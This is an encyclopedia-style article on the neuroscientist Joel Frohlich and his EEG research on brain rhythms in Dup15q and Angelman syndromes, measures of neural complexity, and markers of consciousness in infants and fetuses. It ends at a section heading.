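# Joel Frohlich: neuroscientist and science writer on consciousness

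## Education, research posts and present role

Joel Frohlich is a neuroscientist and science writer who studies how to tell from brain activity whether someone is conscious, especially when that person cannot say so. Frohlich trained at the University of California, Los Angeles, first studying the brain rhythms of children with rare genetic disorders and later patients with brain injuries. In 2022 Frohlich moved to the University of Tübingen in Germany and extended this research to newborns and fetuses. Frohlich has also written essays for general readers, including a 2019 proposal for testing whether an AI is conscious.

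In this work, a being is "conscious" if there is something it is like to be that being, for instance if it feels pain or sees colours. This is separate from intelligence and from self-consciousness, the awareness of oneself as a self. In *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026) asked attendees at two leading conferences on consciousness when consciousness and self-consciousness begin. The most common answers were that consciousness begins before birth, after 24 weeks of gestation, and that self-consciousness begins after six months of age. Consciousness also doesn't require responding to anything, since a person in a vivid dream has experiences while ignoring the room. This causes most of the practical difficulty, because we ordinarily learn about other people's experience from what they say and do.

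### Doctoral work at UCLA, 2013 to 2018

Frohlich was a PhD student of Shafali Jeste at UCLA from 2013 to 2018, according to *Joel Frohlich, PhD*, his entry in Neurotree, a database of academic mentors and their students. *About Joel Frohlich*, a profile on a Springer Nature site for researchers, also dates his doctorate to 2018. Jeste is a child neurologist who works on autism and related developmental disorders. Frohlich's job in the group was to look for biomarkers, which are measurable biological signs of a disease process or of a response to treatment.

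Drug trials in children with intellectual disability need biomarkers because some of the children do not speak, and any benefit may be slow to appear and hard to score. Frohlich's UCLA dissertation, *Neurophysiological Oscillations as Biomarkers of Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, proposed two uses for a brain measurement. It could show that a drug is acting on its intended molecule, which is known as target engagement. It could also serve as a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement that stands in for the clinical benefit itself. A surrogate needs much stronger support, since a drug might push a brain rhythm towards normal without changing the child's daily life.

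The dissertation dealt with two disorders that are nearly genetic opposites. Children with Dup15q syndrome have extra copies of a stretch of chromosome 15, while most children with Angelman syndrome lack part or all of the maternal copy of that stretch. Both disorders involve epilepsy and intellectual disability, and their symptoms overlap with those of autism. They are useful for biomarker research because their genetic cause is known. The stretch contains UBE3A, a gene involved in synapse development, and several genes for GABA-A receptors, which mediate much of the brain's inhibition. An unusual brain rhythm in these children therefore has only a few likely genetic causes, whereas in autism at large the causes are much harder to narrow down.

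Frohlich used electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp pick up the small voltage changes that large populations of neurons in the cortex produce together. EEG cannot pick out single cells and locates activity only roughly, but it is harmless and does not require the child to follow instructions. Frohlich, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Neural complexity is a common denominator of human consciousness across diverse regimes*, add that EEG is inexpensive and easy to set up at a bedside or in an operating room. Their recordings used 19 electrodes.

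When many neurons grow more and less active in step, the voltage at the scalp rises and falls in a regular pattern called a brain rhythm, or oscillation. A raw EEG trace mixes many of these rhythms. Researchers separate them with methods such as the Fourier transform, which rewrites the trace as a sum of waves of different frequencies. *A methodological guideline for consciousness assessment via neural electrophysiological activity* (2025) explains that each wave has an amplitude, which reflects how strong the synchronised activity is at that frequency, and a phase, the point the wave has reached in its cycle. By convention, researchers group the frequencies into bands with Greek names. In 2022, Frohlich and colleagues used 1 to 4 cycles per second for delta, 4 to 8 for theta and 16 to 32 for beta, though other laboratories draw the lines slightly differently. In the dissertation, Frohlich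 linked unusually strong beta rhythms to Dup15q syndrome and unusually strong delta rhythms to Angelman syndrome.

Frohlich also spent ten months as an intern at the drug company F. Hoffmann-La Roche in Basel, before or during the PhD. The internship had ended by 2018, since an undated author biography in The Creativity Post mentions it as finished while Frohlich was still a student. The biography doesn't describe the project. Frohlich found a lasting collaborator at Roche in Joerg Hipp, a neuroscientist who works on EEG measures for rare diseases. A 2021 paper listed in Neurotree, with Hipp as first author and Frohlich as second, found that EEG abnormalities in Angelman syndrome correlate with symptom severity. One would want at least such a correlation before treating an EEG measure as a surrogate endpoint, but it doesn't yet show that changing the EEG would change the symptoms.

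Biographies from Frohlich's student years describe the PhD topic slightly differently. Big Think's *Joel Frohlich* gives it as biomarkers of autism, while The Creativity Post gives the broader "neurodevelopmental disorders", which fits the finished dissertation better. The Creativity Post also mentions an interest in consciousness as an emergent phenomenon, one that arises when many simple parts interact and exchange information, so the change in Frohlich's research after 2018 was not sudden.

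### Consciousness research with Martin Monti, 2018 to 2021

Frohlich stayed at UCLA for his first postdoctoral job, spending three years in Martin Monti's laboratory. Neurotree dates the job from 2018 to 2021, and his Nautilus author page also gives its length as three years and describes the subject only as consciousness. Monti studies disorders of consciousness, which can follow a severe brain injury. Patients in the vegetative state, which doctors now often call "unresponsive wakefulness syndrome", have periods of wakefulness but show no sign of awareness. Patients in the minimally conscious state show some signs, but not reliably. In 2010 Monti was first author of a well-known paper on patients with such disorders who could alter their brain activity at will. These patients have covert consciousness, which means they have experiences and may understand what people at the bedside are saying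 but cannot show it by moving or speaking.

Some of Frohlich's work there involved brain-injured patients. Neurotree lists a 2021 paper on whether a particular EEG pattern under sedation predicts a good outcome after traumatic brain injury, and a 2022 paper on brain rhythms as patients recover consciousness in the acute phase of such injuries.

Research like this generally aims to find markers of consciousness, which are brain responses or behaviours that count as evidence of experience. Finding a marker is stronger evidence than failing to find one. If a patient changes their brain activity on request, that is hard to explain unless they understood the request. A patient who doesn't respond may be unconscious, but may also be deaf, asleep, confused or unwilling.

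Researchers usually look for a marker of consciousness by recording the brains of people known to be conscious or unconscious at the time, finding a measurement that separates the two states, and then applying it to people whose state is unknown. Frohlich and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that the problems with this method depend on whom researchers study first. If they start with patients in the vegetative and minimally conscious states, they have to rely on bedside diagnoses, which are often wrong. The state of healthy volunteers who fall asleep or receive an anaesthetic is more certain, but a measurement that works in healthy brains may fail in the damaged brains it is meant for. I would add that sleep is not a perfect benchmark either, because people dream; the 2022 paper refers only to "diminished" consciousness in non-REM sleep.

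Delta waves seem a good candidate for a sign of unconsciousness, but they are hard to interpret. According to the 2025 guideline, these large, slow waves are prominent in deep non-REM sleep, under the anaesthetic propofol, and in patients with disorders of consciousness, especially unresponsive ones. The proposed mechanism is that the brain's arousal systems, which work through acetylcholine and noradrenaline, normally suppress delta waves, so the waves emerge when arousal drops. But even with propofol, the pattern depends on how the anaesthetist gives the drug. After a single rapid dose, a brief surge of large delta waves marks the loss of consciousness. With a slow infusion, a rise in beta power corresponds more closely to the moment when people stop responding, though that doesn't establish that they have stopped having experiences.

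The children from the doctoral project offered a way around the problem with the recipe. Their EEGs are highly abnormal, but nobody doubts that they are conscious when awake, because they communicate and respond to people. Frohlich could therefore use them to check whether a proposed marker still works in an unusual brain. He did this most fully in a 2022 paper whose twelve authors include Jeste, Hipp and Monti, nearly everyone he had worked for up to then. He and his co-authors suggest that markers which pass the check are worth trying in covert consciousness and in anaesthesia awareness, where a patient regains consciousness during an operation.

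### The move to Tübingen in 2022

Frohlich had left UCLA by the time that paper appeared in December 2022. Its affiliation list puts UCLA's psychology department first and gives the Institute for Neuromodulation and Neurotechnology at the University and University Hospital of Tübingen as his "present address", which usually means that an author has moved since doing the work. Neurotree dates his Tübingen affiliation from 2022.

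A 2024 Helmholtz Munich press release, *New insights into human brain development*, describes the institute as a group of about 25 physicians, neuroscientists, engineers and computer scientists, founded in 2020. The institute works on neuromodulation, which means influencing how the brain works by acting on it directly. Its methods include implanted "brain pacemakers", magnetic and electrical stimulation, and robotic aids for rehabilitation after brain damage. Alireza Gharabaghi, a professor at the institute, became Frohlich's main co-author there.

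Nautilus describes Frohlich's job in Tübingen as postdoctoral research on brain stimulation. His best-known papers from these years continue with the older question about consciousness. *Paradoxical pharmacological dissociations result from drugs that enhance delta oscillations* (Frohlich, Mediano and colleagues, 2023) reviews drugs that produce sleep-like delta waves in people who remain conscious, which extends the puzzle from rare genetic disorders to ordinary volunteers. Gharabaghi was the senior author. Pedro Mediano, then at Imperial College London and Cambridge, works on the mathematics of measuring complexity in brain signals. He also co-authored the 2022 paper and the 2024 fetal study.

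Tübingen also had a centre for fetal magnetoencephalography (fMEG), which UCLA could not offer Frohlich. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces. The fetal version uses a concave array of sensors, shaped to the mother's abdomen, to record the fetal brain's responses to sounds noninvasively. Hubert Preissl works at this centre and at a diabetes research institute that Helmholtz Munich runs at the university.

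Preissl's group had begun studying consciousness independently of Frohlich. In *Evaluating Complexity of Fetal MEG Signals* (2019), Moser, Bensaid and colleagues had already compared several measures of complexity, roughly how varied and hard to compress a brain signal is, to see whether any could help quantify consciousness before and shortly after birth. Julia Moser, the first author, later led research on whether fetuses can learn sequences of tones in the last three months of pregnancy, and by 2023 had moved to the University of Minnesota. Frohlich arrived with experience of using complexity measures to study children and sleepers. In 2024 Frohlich, Moser, Preissl, Gharabaghi and others published a study of how the complexity of brain responses changes around birth, and the result contradicted Frohlich's expectation.

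With Tim Bayne, a professor of philosophy at Monash University in Australia, Frohlich led an international review of the evidence on infant consciousness. *New research sheds fresh light on the mystery of infant consciousness* (Frohlich, 2023) summarises the review for other researchers. A philosopher's help makes sense here because there is no group of newborns known for certain to be conscious or unconscious on which to calibrate a measurement. Babies cannot report their experiences, and adults cannot remember being babies. Researchers can only take markers from adults and argue about how well they apply to infants. Most of the conference attendees whom Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers surveyed thought that newborns are conscious, but no single view of when consciousness begins won a majority.

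### Present role

The most recent dated source for Frohlich's post is a press release about the fetal study from Universitätsklinikum Tübingen (2024). The German version is dated 23 February 2024, and the English version lists Frohlich at the Institute for Neuromodulation and Neurotechnology. The Nautilus biography gives Frohlich's job title as postdoctoral researcher but is undated; the newest essay under it is from 1 April 2024. Neurotree's Tübingen entry has a starting year but no end year, so Frohlich may still be there, or the entry may be out of date. These sources don't establish which post Frohlich holds in late 2026.

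Frohlich also has some connection with the Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies in Santa Monica, California. Neurotree's *Nicco R. Reggente, Ph.D* lists Reggente, a neuroscientist with a doctorate from UCLA, as a co-founder of the institute, affiliated with it since 2019. Reggente researches technology there that uses brain imaging to tailor treatment or training to the individual. Frohlich's 2023 article on infant consciousness ends with a note that it was adapted from a press release from the institute, which suggests that the institute had a stake in the review.

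The institute is listed eighth among the affiliations on the 2022 paper, which is weak evidence that Frohlich held a post there. Journals generally number affiliations in the order of the authors, and Frohlich is the first author, so the eighth affiliation most likely belongs to a co-author. The June 2023 paper on drugs and delta waves does not list the institute.

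## Brain waves in genetic disorders and the puzzle of delta waves in waking children

Frohlich's dissertation compares two disorders of the same stretch of chromosome 15. Everyone inherits one copy of the stretch from each parent. In most human neurons, only the mother's copy of the gene UBE3A is active, a pattern called imprinting, but both copies of three nearby genes for GABA-A receptors are active. An extra copy of the stretch from the father should therefore add GABA-A receptor genes without adding any UBE3A protein. A small mutation in the mother's UBE3A gene removes the protein and leaves the receptor genes alone. By recording brain waves in children with different versions of the two disorders, Frohlich could narrow down which genes an unusual brain rhythm depends on.

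### The beta rhythm in Dup15q syndrome

Children with Dup15q syndrome have unusually strong beta waves. Frohlich, Senturk and colleagues proposed these waves as a biomarker of the syndrome in *A Quantitative Electrophysiological Biomarker of Duplication 15q11.2-q13.1 Syndrome* (2016). According to UCLA Health's *Autism biomarker seen as boon for new treatments*, the team first recorded 11 children with the syndrome, 10 children of similar age and IQ who had autism without the duplication, and nine typically developing children. It then recorded a larger group at a meeting of a family support organisation. The Dup15q children had stronger beta waves than both comparison groups, so these waves aren't just a sign of autism or intellectual disability.

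In 2019 Frohlich, Reiter and colleagues compared 27 children with Dup15q syndrome to 14 typically developing children (*Mechanisms underlying the EEG biomarker in Dup15q syndrome*). They left out children with epilepsy and those on epilepsy drugs that act on GABA. Beta power was higher in the Dup15q group between about 20 and 28 hertz (Hz, cycles per second), with a peak at 23.1 Hz. The group averages lay about one standard deviation apart (Cohen's d averaged 1.06 across the scalp), which is a large difference but still leaves a good deal of overlap between the groups.

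To find out which genes were responsible, the team gave 12 healthy adults 5 mg of midazolam, a sedative that strengthens GABA's effect at GABA-A receptors. An hour later, beta power at three central electrodes had risen by about 30%, and the rise peaked at 23.0 Hz, almost exactly where the children's rhythm peaks. The team also examined two children whose duplication came from the father. A 13-year-old boy had more beta power than the main group's average, and an 8-year-old girl had about the average amount at 23 Hz.

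These two children have the rhythm even though their neurons presumably make a normal amount of UBE3A protein, so extra UBE3A is not necessary for it. The midazolam result shows that stronger GABA-A signalling is enough to produce a similar rhythm in people with an ordinary chromosome 15. Since the duplication includes three GABA-A receptor genes, those genes are the leading candidates for the cause.

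The reasoning that rules out UBE3A is sound but rests on two children. An earlier study that looked for the rhythm by eye found it in three of four children with paternal duplications, so one apparently lacked it. The midazolam comparison is weaker, because the drug's effect was strongest over the centre of the scalp and the children's rhythm was strongest over the front. Studies of post-mortem brains also haven't clearly shown that the extra receptor genes are more active. Children with two extra copies of the stretch didn't have significantly stronger beta waves than children with one, which doesn't fit well with a simple gene-dose account.

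Saravanapandian, Frohlich and colleagues think UBE3A probably still contributes, because it affects how GABA circuits develop (*Properties of beta oscillations in Dup15q syndrome*, 2020). They studied 41 children and found the rhythm very stable. In ten children recorded at least ten months apart, the agreement between visits was 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the frequency of the beta peak accounted for only 17% of the variation in daily living skills, so I would trust the rhythm more as a sign that a drug is reaching GABA receptors than as a stand-in for clinical benefit.

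### Delta, theta and beta in Angelman syndrome

Angelman syndrome affects about 1 person in 12,000, according to the review *Electroencephalographic (EEG) Biomarkers in Genetic Neurodevelopmental Disorders*. Clinicians had described its large delta waves for nearly 30 years before Sidorov, Deck and colleagues (2017) first measured them against a control group in *Delta rhythmicity is a reliable EEG biomarker in Angelman syndrome*. They found higher delta power across the scalp during both waking and sleep, and they also found higher delta power in mice without a working maternal copy of the gene affected in the syndrome.

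Frohlich then split the children by genotype. The review *Neural excitation/inhibition imbalance and neurodevelopmental pathology in human copy number variant syndromes* lists 37 children with a deletion, 30 with another cause, such as a mutation in UBE3A alone, and 48 controls. The deletion group had more delta and theta power and less beta power than the non-deletion group. Its children were also younger, averaging 4.6 years compared with 7.3, and delta power falls with age, so a fair comparison has to correct for age.

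| Group | UBE3A in most neurons | GABA-A receptor genes | EEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dup15q, extra copy from mother | Raised | Extra | Strong beta |
| Dup15q, extra copy from father | Presumably normal | Extra | Strong beta (two children) |
| Angelman, deletion | Missing | One copy missing | Very strong delta; more theta and less beta than without a deletion |
| Angelman, no deletion | Missing or faulty | Intact | Strong delta |

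Beta power thus follows the GABA-A genes in both disorders. In the dissertation, Frohlich also attributed the theta difference to these genes. Delta is strong even in children who still have all their receptor genes, so he attributed it mainly to the loss of UBE3A and proposed that losing the receptor genes as well makes it stronger.

### Awake, with the EEG of deep sleep

Waking children with Angelman syndrome have more than eleven times as much EEG power at 2.8 Hz as typically developing children. A signal that large is easy to measure, which makes it convenient for drug trials. Frohlich and Monti asked what this signal implies about consciousness.

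In deep sleep, each delta wave reflects a cycle in which cortical neurons fire together and then fall silent together for up to half a second. Large delta waves therefore seem to indicate that the cortex is repeatedly falling silent. Yet children with Angelman syndrome, who have these waves while awake, imitate new actions as readily as typically developing children do, and those who don't speak may use gestures or communication devices.

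In *High-voltage, diffuse delta rhythms coincide with wakeful consciousness and complexity*, Frohlich, Bird and colleagues (2020) considered whether intellectual disability explains the unusual EEG. That explanation doesn't resolve the puzzle, because a child with a severe disability who acts on purpose is still conscious. Children with Dup15q syndrome also have similar levels of disability without the delta waves.

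If these children have strong delta waves both awake and asleep, something else in their EEG might change when they lose consciousness. Frohlich and Monti looked at neural complexity. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory holds that a conscious brain needs a large repertoire of different states and must also integrate them into a whole. Neurons that all fire in sync have a small repertoire, so large delta waves should mean low complexity.

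### Lempel-Ziv complexity by hand

One common measure of complexity comes from a compression algorithm that Lempel and Ziv published in 1976. The researcher turns the EEG into a string of digits, writing 1 when the voltage is above its median and 0 when it isn't. The algorithm reads the string from left to right and cuts it into chunks. It keeps adding digits to a chunk as long as the same sequence also starts earlier in the string, even if the two copies overlap. Once the chunk is new, the algorithm starts another. If the string ends first, the unfinished chunk still counts.

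Take 16 digits that simply alternate, 0101010101010101:

0 | 1 | 01010101010101

The opening 0 is new, and so is the 1. Everything after that copies the string from its beginning, so there are only three chunks. Now take a more varied string, 0110100010110101:

0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 0101 | 10101

The first two digits are each a chunk. The next chunk is 10, because 1 has appeared before but 10 has not. The same rule then gives 100, 0101 and 10101, for a total of six chunks.

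To compare recordings of different lengths, researchers multiply the count by log₂(N)/N, where N is the number of digits. For these strings the factor is 4/16, so they score 0.75 and 1.5. Very short strings can score above 1, while a long random string scores close to 1. Both strings contain eight zeros and eight ones, so their scores differ only because the digits are in a different order. A minute of EEG at 200 samples per second gives 12,000 digits, and an alternating string of that length would still have only three chunks.

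Pure noise also gets a high score, so Lempel-Ziv complexity measures variety, not useful organisation. Partly for this reason, the 2020 study added a second measure based on sample entropy, which depends on how often similar stretches of signal still match one sample later. If they usually do, the signal is predictable and its entropy is low.

### The 2020 study of sleep and waking

Frohlich and colleagues started with 161 recordings from 99 participants and found 35 children whose recordings contained both sleep and wakefulness. The children were between 13 months and almost 11 years old, and 25 of them had a deletion. The team calculated both complexity measures at 20 timescales and compared each child's sleep with the same child's wakefulness.

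Both measures of complexity were higher in wakefulness than in sleep, with median effect sizes of 0.63 for Lempel-Ziv complexity and 0.69 for entropy. The team then made the test harder by comparing the waking segments with the most delta activity to the sleep segments least likely to contain dreams. The effect sizes barely changed, at 0.64 and 0.67.

In the harder test, slow delta power (1 to 2.2 Hz) still differed between sleep and waking, with an effect size of 0.60, so complexity had only a slight advantage on raw effect size. The better evidence for complexity is that when the team statistically removed the contribution of delta power, the effects grew to 2.42 for Lempel-Ziv complexity and 1.92 for entropy. The correction probably also removes much of the variation between children, so I wouldn't read those figures as a fourfold or threefold improvement.

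For the harder test, the team identified dreamless sleep by slow activity over the back of the head, following earlier research on dreaming. This is a weakness, because a later blinded study found no such marker of dreaming in EEG power.

### The argument about delta waves

Frohlich, Toker and Monti (2021), in *Consciousness Among Delta Waves*, turned the Angelman result into a general argument, published in the journal *Brain*. The paradox has four parts:

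1. During large delta waves, neurons across the cortex repeatedly fall silent together.
2. Consciousness depends on an active cortex.
3. So people whose EEG consists mainly of large delta waves should be unconscious.
4. Some people with this kind of EEG are clearly conscious.

These claims can't all be true. Frohlich and colleagues reject the first, at least as a universal rule. Large delta waves at the scalp needn't mean that the whole cortex is silent.

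One possible explanation is that the waves come from a few places. Currents spread through the head and synchronised signals add up, so a minority of tightly synchronised neurons can dominate the scalp recording while the rest of the cortex keeps working. Recordings from inside the skulls of 18 adults with epilepsy support this. On average, about a tenth of the electrodes picked up large delta waves while the patients were awake, mostly away from the area where seizures began. In Angelman syndrome the waves would have to come from several sources, because a single source would make the waves at different electrodes more coordinated than they are. *From macro to micro*, a later review of slow-wave sleep, also suggests that the local nature of slow waves may explain the paradox.

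Another possibility is that these delta waves occur without neurons falling silent. Mice that model Angelman syndrome have strong delta waves in the primary visual cortex. If the waves kept shutting down the same area in children, one would expect the children to have trouble seeing, but there is little evidence that they do.

The size of the waves may have a different cause from their slowness. Neurons in Angelman syndrome have fewer dendritic spines, the small protrusions that receive signals from other neurons. This may raise the neurons' electrical resistance, so that the same current produces a larger voltage.

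Frohlich and colleagues also discuss the idea that consciousness flickers on when neurons fire and off when they fall silent. They think this conflicts with people's normally continuous experience. I don't find that objection decisive for children with Angelman syndrome, because they can't tell us whether their experience is continuous.

The 2021 paper lists many cases of large delta waves in conscious people beyond this one rare syndrome, but the evidence varies in quality. Three of 90 surgical patients squeezed a hand on request while under propofol and showing strong delta waves over the front of the head. A 1957 study found large delta waves in 21 of 157 recordings from patients with liver disease and related conditions, but didn't explicitly state that the patients were awake. Children with Lennox-Gastaut syndrome, a severe epilepsy, also have large delta waves, but their consciousness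 may be clouded.

Angelman syndrome is still the best-measured example, and it refutes the rule that large delta waves always mean unconsciousness. But a brain that has developed without UBE3A may produce delta waves in a way that an injured adult brain doesn't, so the syndrome is little guide to how often the rule fails in a hospital. The drug review that Frohlich and colleagues published in 2023 adds evidence from conscious people whose brains developed normally, in whom some epilepsy drugs, drugs that block acetylcholine receptors, and psychedelics can all produce slow waves.

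### Tests in other brains

In the 2022 paper, Frohlich and colleagues checked whether complexity also works in brains with different rhythms. They trained statistical classifiers to separate waking from non-REM sleep in 34 children with Angelman syndrome, then tested them on 37 neurotypical children and 11 with Dup15q syndrome. The Dup15q group is a useful opposite case because these children's fast beta waves can persist into sleep.

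The team scored each classifier by the chance that it would rank a random waking recording above a random sleeping one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Entropy measures, which include Lempel-Ziv complexity, beat measures of brain rhythm in all 18 comparisons, 12 of them significantly. With one method of choosing the measures, entropy at single electrodes scored 1.00 in both test groups and the absolute power of brain rhythms scored 0.93. With another method, power scored 0.998 and 0.975, so entropy could score only slightly higher.

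Six individual measures scored at least 0.90 in all three groups, but Lempel-Ziv complexity wasn't one of them. Four of the six were versions of permutation entropy, which ranks three samples at a time from lowest to highest and measures how evenly the six possible orders occur.

Vivid dreams are common in REM sleep, so a good marker of consciousness should indicate that a person is conscious then, even though they are asleep. The study could not test this because the naps contained too little REM sleep.

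Patients with severe brain injuries, whom Frohlich also studied with Monti, most need such a marker. One study cited in the 2021 paper found the most delta power in vegetative patients, less in minimally conscious patients and least in healthy people. But Frohlich and colleagues cite estimates that between 9% and 43% of patients with disorders of consciousness are covertly conscious, so a doctor who relied on delta waves alone could miss some of them. The researchers recommend using complexity alongside delta power.

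Many other groups also study complexity, and the review *Consciousness and complexity* found 182 original studies. The best-tested method is the perturbational complexity index, in which researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure the complexity of its response. In one study of 150 people, it separated the responsive from the unresponsive without error. By comparison, the 2021 paper cites tests of Lempel-Ziv complexity in resting EEG that had at most 27 participants each. However, the magnetic method needs complicated equipment.

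*Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (October 2025) reports that suitable measures of spontaneous activity can also distinguish wakefulness from anaesthesia. In a computer model of the brain, the conditions that produced complex responses to a pulse also produced complex activity at rest. These results make a simple bedside recording more promising, but distinguishing wakefulness from anaesthesia is easier than detecting covert consciousness after a brain injury.

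## When consciousness begins in infants and fetuses

Doctors know that an unresponsive patient used to be conscious, but nobody can assume the same of a newborn. This uncertainty affects medical care. Frohlich and Bayne (2024) write in *Markers of consciousness in infants* that some surgeons still operated on infants without anaesthesia in the 1980s, and that around the year 2000, newborns in intensive care routinely underwent procedures such as intubation without pain relief. Anaesthetics also carry risks for infants, so doctors have to weigh those risks against suffering they cannot measure.

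### Early and late onset

Researchers disagree about whether consciousness begins early (in the last three months of pregnancy or around birth) or late (around the first birthday or afterwards). In 2003, the philosopher Peter Carruthers and the psychologists Josef Perner and Zoltan Dienes published influential arguments for a late start. Such arguments usually rest on higher-order theories, according to which a sensation is conscious only if the person has, or at least could have, a thought about it. On this view, a baby might react to a pinprick without feeling anything, because it can't yet think of itself as being in pain. Children learn to think about mental states slowly, so these theories favour a late date.

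Those who favour an early start think that a being can have an experience without thinking about it. According to global workspace theory, for instance, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to memory, attention and other systems.

Frohlich favours an early start for consciousness. *When does the first spark of human consciousness ignite?*, Frohlich's 2024 essay for the magazine Psyche, answers the objection that babies have no self. Adults can lose their sense of self in music, sex or meditation and still have experiences, so consciousness doesn't need a self. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a baby must first have a concept of "I", but it is weaker against higher-order theories, because an adult absorbed in music could still notice the experience at any moment, and a newborn perhaps could not.

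### The local-global test

Some of the most direct evidence that consciousness begins early comes from the local-global test, which Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues introduced in 2009 for patients with disorders of consciousness. The participant hears sequences of four tones, made up of a usual tone (A) and a different one (B). In one half of the test, the participant first hears AAAB thirty times in a row. After that, three quarters of the sequences are still AAAB and the rest are AAAA.

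The B at the end of AAAB is a local oddity because it differs from the tones just before it. After thirty repetitions of AAAB, though, the B is expected. AAAA is then a global oddity because it breaks the pattern across sequences, even though all its tones are the same. In the other half of the test, AAAA is the repeated sequence and AAAB breaks the pattern, which lets researchers separate the effect of a broken pattern from the effect of the tones themselves.

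A brain can detect a local oddity by comparing each tone with the last few. To detect a global one, it has to remember a whole sequence for several seconds and compare it with the next. In the adult studies that Moser's group cites, comatose patients and sleepers did not show the brain response to a broken pattern, so researchers treat it as a marker of consciousness. But the response itself shows only that the brain has learned the pattern. It indicates experience in infants only if they resemble adults in this respect, and they might learn such patterns without awareness. In BBC Science Focus' *We may have to rethink consciousness completely. Here's why*, Frohlich describes the response as a sign of working memory and only possibly of consciousness.

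### The Tübingen studies of newborns and fetuses

Julia Moser's group at Tübingen gave the test to newborns and fetuses, using MEG. Frohlich was not an author of either study.

Moser, Schleger and colleagues (2020), in *Magnetoencephalographic signatures of hierarchical rule learning in newborns*, started with 33 infants and got usable recordings from 20, who were aged 13 to 59 days. The infants clearly responded to local oddities 200 to 400 milliseconds after the start of the last tone. The researchers had planned to look for responses to global oddities between 800 and 1,000 milliseconds, but they found no response in that window.

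They then searched the whole period after the last tone in the 15 infants who had data from both halves of the test, and found a late response to broken patterns between 720 and 745 milliseconds. It was strong in the five infants whose heart rate varied most, a sign of being awake or in active sleep, and absent in the five whose heart rate varied least. This makes sense if a baby has to be alert to learn the rule. But the result comes from five babies and a 25-millisecond window that the researchers chose after seeing the data, and Moser and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory. The infants had also heard the same test one to four times before birth, so the study can't show how quickly a newborn learns the pattern from scratch.

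*Magnetoencephalographic signatures of conscious processing before birth* (Moser, Schleger and colleagues, 2021) reports the fetal study. The researchers played the tones through a balloon between the mother's abdomen and the sensors. They tested 56 fetuses between weeks 25 and 40 of pregnancy and detected brain activity in 43. Overall, the response to the last tone was stronger when that tone broke the pattern (p = 0.034, below the usual threshold of 0.05). When the researchers split the recordings by age, only those from week 35 onwards showed the effect (p = 0.011).

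Moser and colleagues chose week 35 to split the fetuses into two groups of similar size, and they stress that it does not mark the beginning of consciousness. The evidence that the older fetuses differ from the younger ones is weak, because a direct test of that difference was not significant (p = 0.14). The team also made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some of the positive results may be due to chance.

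The fetuses also showed no general response to local oddities, which is a stranger problem because these should be easier to detect. The neuroscientist Ghislaine Dehaene-Lambertz, a co-author of the newborn study, has questioned whether the fetal result is a local-global effect, because the fetuses may have heard each sequence of four tones as a single sound. A rare AAAA among many AAABs would then be one odd sound in a series, which a brain can detect without being conscious. Frohlich and Bayne report this objection without rebutting it.

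### Looking for several markers together

Individual tests are weak, so Frohlich favours combining them. Bayne, Frohlich, Rhodri Cusack, Moser and Lorina Naci proposed this in their 2023 review, *Consciousness in the Cradle*. They concluded that newborns are probably conscious and that consciousness may begin in late pregnancy. According to Trinity College Dublin's *New research sheds fresh light on mystery of infant consciousness*, they also think that infants are aware of fewer things at once than adults and take longer to grasp them, and that infants' hearing is much more mature than their sight.

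In 2024 Frohlich and Bayne looked for markers that work in adults and also appear in young infants. They found evidence for several by five months:

| Marker | Age at which evidence appears |
|---|---|
| Default mode network linked to an attention network | Birth |
| Response to a broken pattern of tones | Three months; tentative in newborns |
| Control over where to look | Four months |
| Attentional blink | Five months |
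| McGurk effect | Five months; less consistent at four |

The default mode network is a set of brain regions that are active when the mind wanders. As adults recover consciousness after anaesthesia or brain damage, this network and the networks for attention start to influence each other again. In *Typical and disrupted brain circuitry for conscious awareness* (2022), Hu, Cusack and Naci found a similar relationship in nearly 300 newborns.

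In the attentional blink, one stimulus takes up so much attention that people miss another that follows closely. In the same set-up, the blink lasts 200 milliseconds in adults and 1,200 in five-month-olds. In the McGurk effect, a person who hears "ba" while watching lips form "ga" perceives "da". Adults stop experiencing this illusion when researchers prevent them from being aware of the lip movements, so combining sound and lip movements in this way seems to require consciousness.

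Any one of these markers might appear in an infant who has no experiences. Suppose, hypothetically, that each marker appears in 80% of conscious infants and 30% of unconscious ones. Finding one marker then multiplies the odds of consciousness by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. Finding four multiplies the odds by about 50 if their errors are independent. If all four always appear together for a reason other than consciousness, finding them all still multiplies the odds by only about 2.7.

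General maturation could make these markers appear together, whether or not the infant experiences anything. In the first months, neurons form many new connections, and their long fibres gain the insulation that speeds up signals. This could improve memory, attention and the ability to combine sight with sound all at once. Researchers also validated the markers in adults, so a mistake about how they carry over to infants could affect the whole set. Frohlich and Bayne favour markers from different methods and different theories, which reduces the risk that the markers mislead together but doesn't remove it.

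The ages are also rather spread out for a cluster. Consciousness might be present at birth, with the slower skills developing over the next five months, or it might begin only when the last of them appears. Frohlich and Bayne find it plausible, mainly because of the brain networks, that infants have at least brief periods of consciousness from birth or soon after.

Taylor and Bremner, in *Cluster Kinds and the Developmental Origins of Consciousness*, welcomed the approach but pointed out that other markers suggest a late start. Bayne, Frohlich and colleagues replied in *Infants and markers* (2024). Frohlich and Bayne's paper from later that year contains the general answer that a missing marker counts against consciousness only if conscious beings rarely lack it. Infants can't speak, for example, but neither can many conscious patients. The rule is sensible, though it makes late markers easy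 to dismiss. To meet it, a defender of late onset would need a marker that nearly all conscious people have and young infants lack.

The cluster doesn't show when infants begin to feel pain, either. Scientific American describes a rise in oxygen supply to parts of the cortex in premature babies as evidence that they feel pain. Frohlich and Bayne think researchers don't yet have a well-confirmed way to distinguish pain from nociception, the nervous system's registration of harmful stimuli, in fetuses or young infants.

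### Why the earliest likely date is 24 to 26 weeks

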